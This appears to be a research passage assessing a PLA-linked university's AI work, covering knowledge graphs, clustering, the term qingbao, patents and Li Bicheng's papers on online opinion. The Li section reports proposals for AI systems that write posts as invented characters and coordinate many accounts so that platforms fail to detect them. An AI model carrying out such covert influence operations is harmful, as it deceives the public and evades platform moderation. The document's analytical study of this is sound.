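Beauchamp-Mustafaga looked for signs that the PLA was using generative AI (models that produce text, images or video) to influence opinion online, and noted that researchers in the Strategic Support Force, then the university's parent, had published little on the subject. One article from the force, published in October 2023, reviewed familiar problems with ChatGPT but proposed no research. This is only indirect evidence about the university, and it covers only influence operations in roughly the first year after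 ChatGPT's release. It doesn't rule out other work during that time, such as machine translation by the university's linguists.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. Each fact has a head, a relation and a tail, as in (ship X, based at, port Y). Such a database is never complete, so researchers train models to predict the missing links.

TransE, one of the simplest models, represents each thing and each relation as a list of numbers, like coordinates on a map. It scores a fact by adding the relation to the head and measuring the distance from the result to the tail, ‖head + relation − tail‖. The model treats a fact as more likely when this distance is smaller.

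Suppose the model has placed ship X at (1, 2) and learned that "based at" is a step of (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3). Port Y, at (4, 4), is 1 away from that point and port Z, at (7, 7), is 5 away, so the model predicts that ship X is based at port Y.

The numbers come from training. The program takes a true fact, swaps in a wrong ship or port to make a false fact, and adjusts the numbers until the true fact scores better than the false one by a set margin. It repeats this for every known fact. Real models use hundreds of numbers for each item instead of two.

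If ships W and X are both based at port Y, training TransE pushes them towards the same position, because both have to reach the port by the same step. The model then treats the two ships as alike even if one is a tanker and the other a destroyer. Later models reduce this well-known weakness by representing a ship differently for each relation. A link predicted by any of these models is only a guess, so an analyst would still have to check where the ship is.

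All of this first requires extracting facts from text. In September 2024 NUDT applied for a patent on using language models for event extraction, which is finding events in a text and recording them in a standard form. Shared names are another difficulty. If a program treats two officers called Zhang Wei as one person, it will mix up their postings. Two of Li's papers from 2015 are about telling such people apart.

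The PLA also buys this technology. In *Private Eyes* (2023), an earlier report for Recorded Future, Haver describes a DataExa intelligence platform that collects foreign military information from the internet and arranges it in a knowledge graph. The company names the joint staff department of a PLA theatre command as a customer.

### Data mining

Data mining means looking for patterns in large amounts of data, often without knowing in advance what they are. A common technique is clustering, which groups similar items. One of Li's 2016 papers is about clustering images quickly with a method called binary k-means.

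Ordinary k-means starts with a chosen number of centre points. The program assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The binary version reduces each item to a string of ones and zeros, so the program can measure the distance between two items by counting the digits that differ. This is much faster but loses some detail. Li's title also mentions a convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used on images, which presumably turned each picture into numbers for the clustering.

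Speed is important because comparing every pair in a collection of one million documents takes about 500 billion comparisons. One of Li's papers on names uses a shortcut called locality-sensitive hashing, which puts items that are probably similar into the same bucket. The program then compares only items that share a bucket, so it can miss matches between items in different buckets.

According to Haver, researchers at an institute of the state-owned defence contractor CETC used a web crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) to gather military news for a 2017 paper. They extracted the key information and had an algorithm produce topics, such as "US Air Raid on Syrian Base". Such a topic shows that many articles discuss the same thing, but they may all be repeating one mistaken report.

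### Intelligence analysis and the word *qingbao*

Intelligence analysis means judging what collected information shows, for example whether a navy is preparing for an exercise or a war. Chinese-language papers on it are hard to count because the usual word for intelligence, *qingbao* (情报), also means information in the librarian's sense. A specialist in *qingbao* may study foreign armies or help engineers find articles.

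In October 2020, the PLA's ground forces bought a review of 20 years of research on porous materials that draw water out of the air. The project's name includes *qingbao*, and Haver lists it among 50 projects that were very likely related to open-source intelligence. An army has uses for such materials, but a civilian chemist could have ordered the same review.

A search for *qingbao* can also miss relevant work. Only 15 of the 50 projects contain the word in the original Chinese names that Haver gives. The name of one platform for data on foreign militaries uses "open-source data" instead. These projects are purchases rather than papers, but a keyword count of papers would have the same problem.

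Journal titles don't resolve the ambiguity either. Two Chinese journals translate *qingbao* differently in their English titles, the *Journal of Intelligence* and the *Journal of Modern Information*. The second published a study of how the US military manages open-source intelligence. Li's paper on names and hashing appeared in 情报学报, an information science journal that also has *qingbao* in its title. The technique could help an intelligence officer follow one person through thousands of documents, or help a library tell two authors apart.

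A better method is to read at least the abstract and count a paper as military intelligence only if it names a foreign force, a military user or military data. This would include the study of the US military and exclude the one on porous materials. It would also exclude Li's paper unless the text mentions a military use.

Neither Recorded Future report names the university, but some of the material could still involve it, because Haver leaves several buyers in the Strategic Support Force unnamed and cites some papers without giving the authors' institutions.

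### Patents

Whether the university holds any AI patents is unconfirmed. Haver lists five PLA patent applications from 2024 that apply generative AI to intelligence work, three from parts of the Academy of Military Sciences and two from NUDT. The university's absence from this list is weak evidence that it has no AI patents, because the list covers one narrow use of AI and wouldn't normally include a patent on satellite images or network security.

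A patent grant means that an examiner accepted the invention as new and inventive enough, which an application alone does not show. NUDT received a grant for its event-extraction method in January 2025, about four months after applying. Haver mentions no grant for NUDT's satellite software. Even a grant doesn't prove that a system works well or that anyone uses it. Haver did not test the technical claims and warns that developers have an incentive to exaggerate.

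Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in purchasing records from the PLA and the defence industry, but could identify only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work. Another 15 were plausible but unconfirmed. Haver doesn't connect any of them to the five PLA patent applications.

The software supplier TRS reported that customers for its open-source intelligence model included NUDT and the PLA's National Defence University. If that is true, NUDT was buying intelligence software while seeking patents on software of its own.

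### Li Bicheng and online opinion

Li is best known for work on influencing opinion online. RAND, an American research organisation, has published several studies of this work. One of them, *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023), traces it back to at least 2016, when Li called for the PLA to get better at "online information deception". In 2019 Li complained that automated posts ignored differences in personality, age and occupation, so platforms easily spotted and deleted them. Li proposed a system that would take instructions on topic and tone, write posts to suit invented characters and coordinate many accounts.

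Marcellino and colleagues argue that large language models have since solved much of the writing problem. Li's methods changed more slowly. A January 2023 paper on putting emotion into generated text still used a version of BERT, a Google language model that predates ChatGPT.

It is unconfirmed how much of this work, if any, belongs to the university in Zhengzhou. RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023) describes Li's former employer as the PLA's top information warfare research institute. The university would fit that description, but so might other institutions. RAND's *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China learned to stop worrying and love* (2024), a 183-page study of Li's career, is the best place to check.

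The papers' dates are uncertain too. Huaqiao University dates Li's article on a system for "online public opinion struggle" to 2015, while Beauchamp-Mustafaga dates it to October 2016. The difference could matter if Li changed employers around then. Huaqiao's list doesn't show where Li worked at the time, because universities often include work their professors did elsewhere.

The later papers are easier to attribute to an institution. Marcellino and colleagues report that Li lists Huaqiao as an affiliation, although they think the ties to the PLA probably continue. One of Li's co-authors in 2019 worked at Base 311, the PLA's only known unit dedicated to influence operations. By affiliation, the 2019 proposal therefore belongs to Huaqiao and Base 311, and would count as the university's only if another author listed the university in Zhengzhou as an affiliation.

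### From subject matter to military purpose

Many analysts infer a military purpose from a paper's subject and its author's employer. The PLA pays its researchers to be useful to it, and their subjects match its needs. It can use satellite images to find targets and language software to read foreign documents. RAND reasons this way about Li, citing the PLA career, the military journal and the connection to Base 311, and concludes that Li's articles are a "harbinger" of a flood of AI-assisted influence operations.

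The same methods also have ordinary uses. Software that finds ships can also find flooded roads, translation software works as well on a medical journal as on a captured manual, and a program that detects unusual network traffic may be purely defensive. A purchase that looks like intelligence work can also have a peaceful aim. One of the three likely purchases that Haver identified was a system to search the internet for early signs of infectious disease. The university has its own surveyors and network defenders, so it has reasons to publish on these subjects without a particular weapon or operation in mind.

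The objection is convincing for papers that only describe a method, such as Li's paper on image search, where nothing in the title suggests a military use. It is much weaker for work with a stated military purpose. *网络舆论斗争的全域一体化联合作战* (Li, 2016), published in a defence journal run by NUDT's predecessor, applies the PLA's term "integrated joint operations" to the struggle over online opinion. A patent application from Kantian, a company that sells satellite data services to the PLA, lists aircraft carriers, destroyers and submarines among the targets its software should recognise.

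A stated military purpose doesn't prove military use. The Washington Times (2024), reporting on RAND's long study, described Li as leading the Chinese military into adopting AI. Eight months earlier, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had found no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations, but argued that it could if it chose. The PLA probably has some interest in a paper from the university in Zhengzhou, because it employs the researchers. Showing what the PLA wanted the work for would require further evidence, such as a named military user, a funding record or a dataset of military targets.
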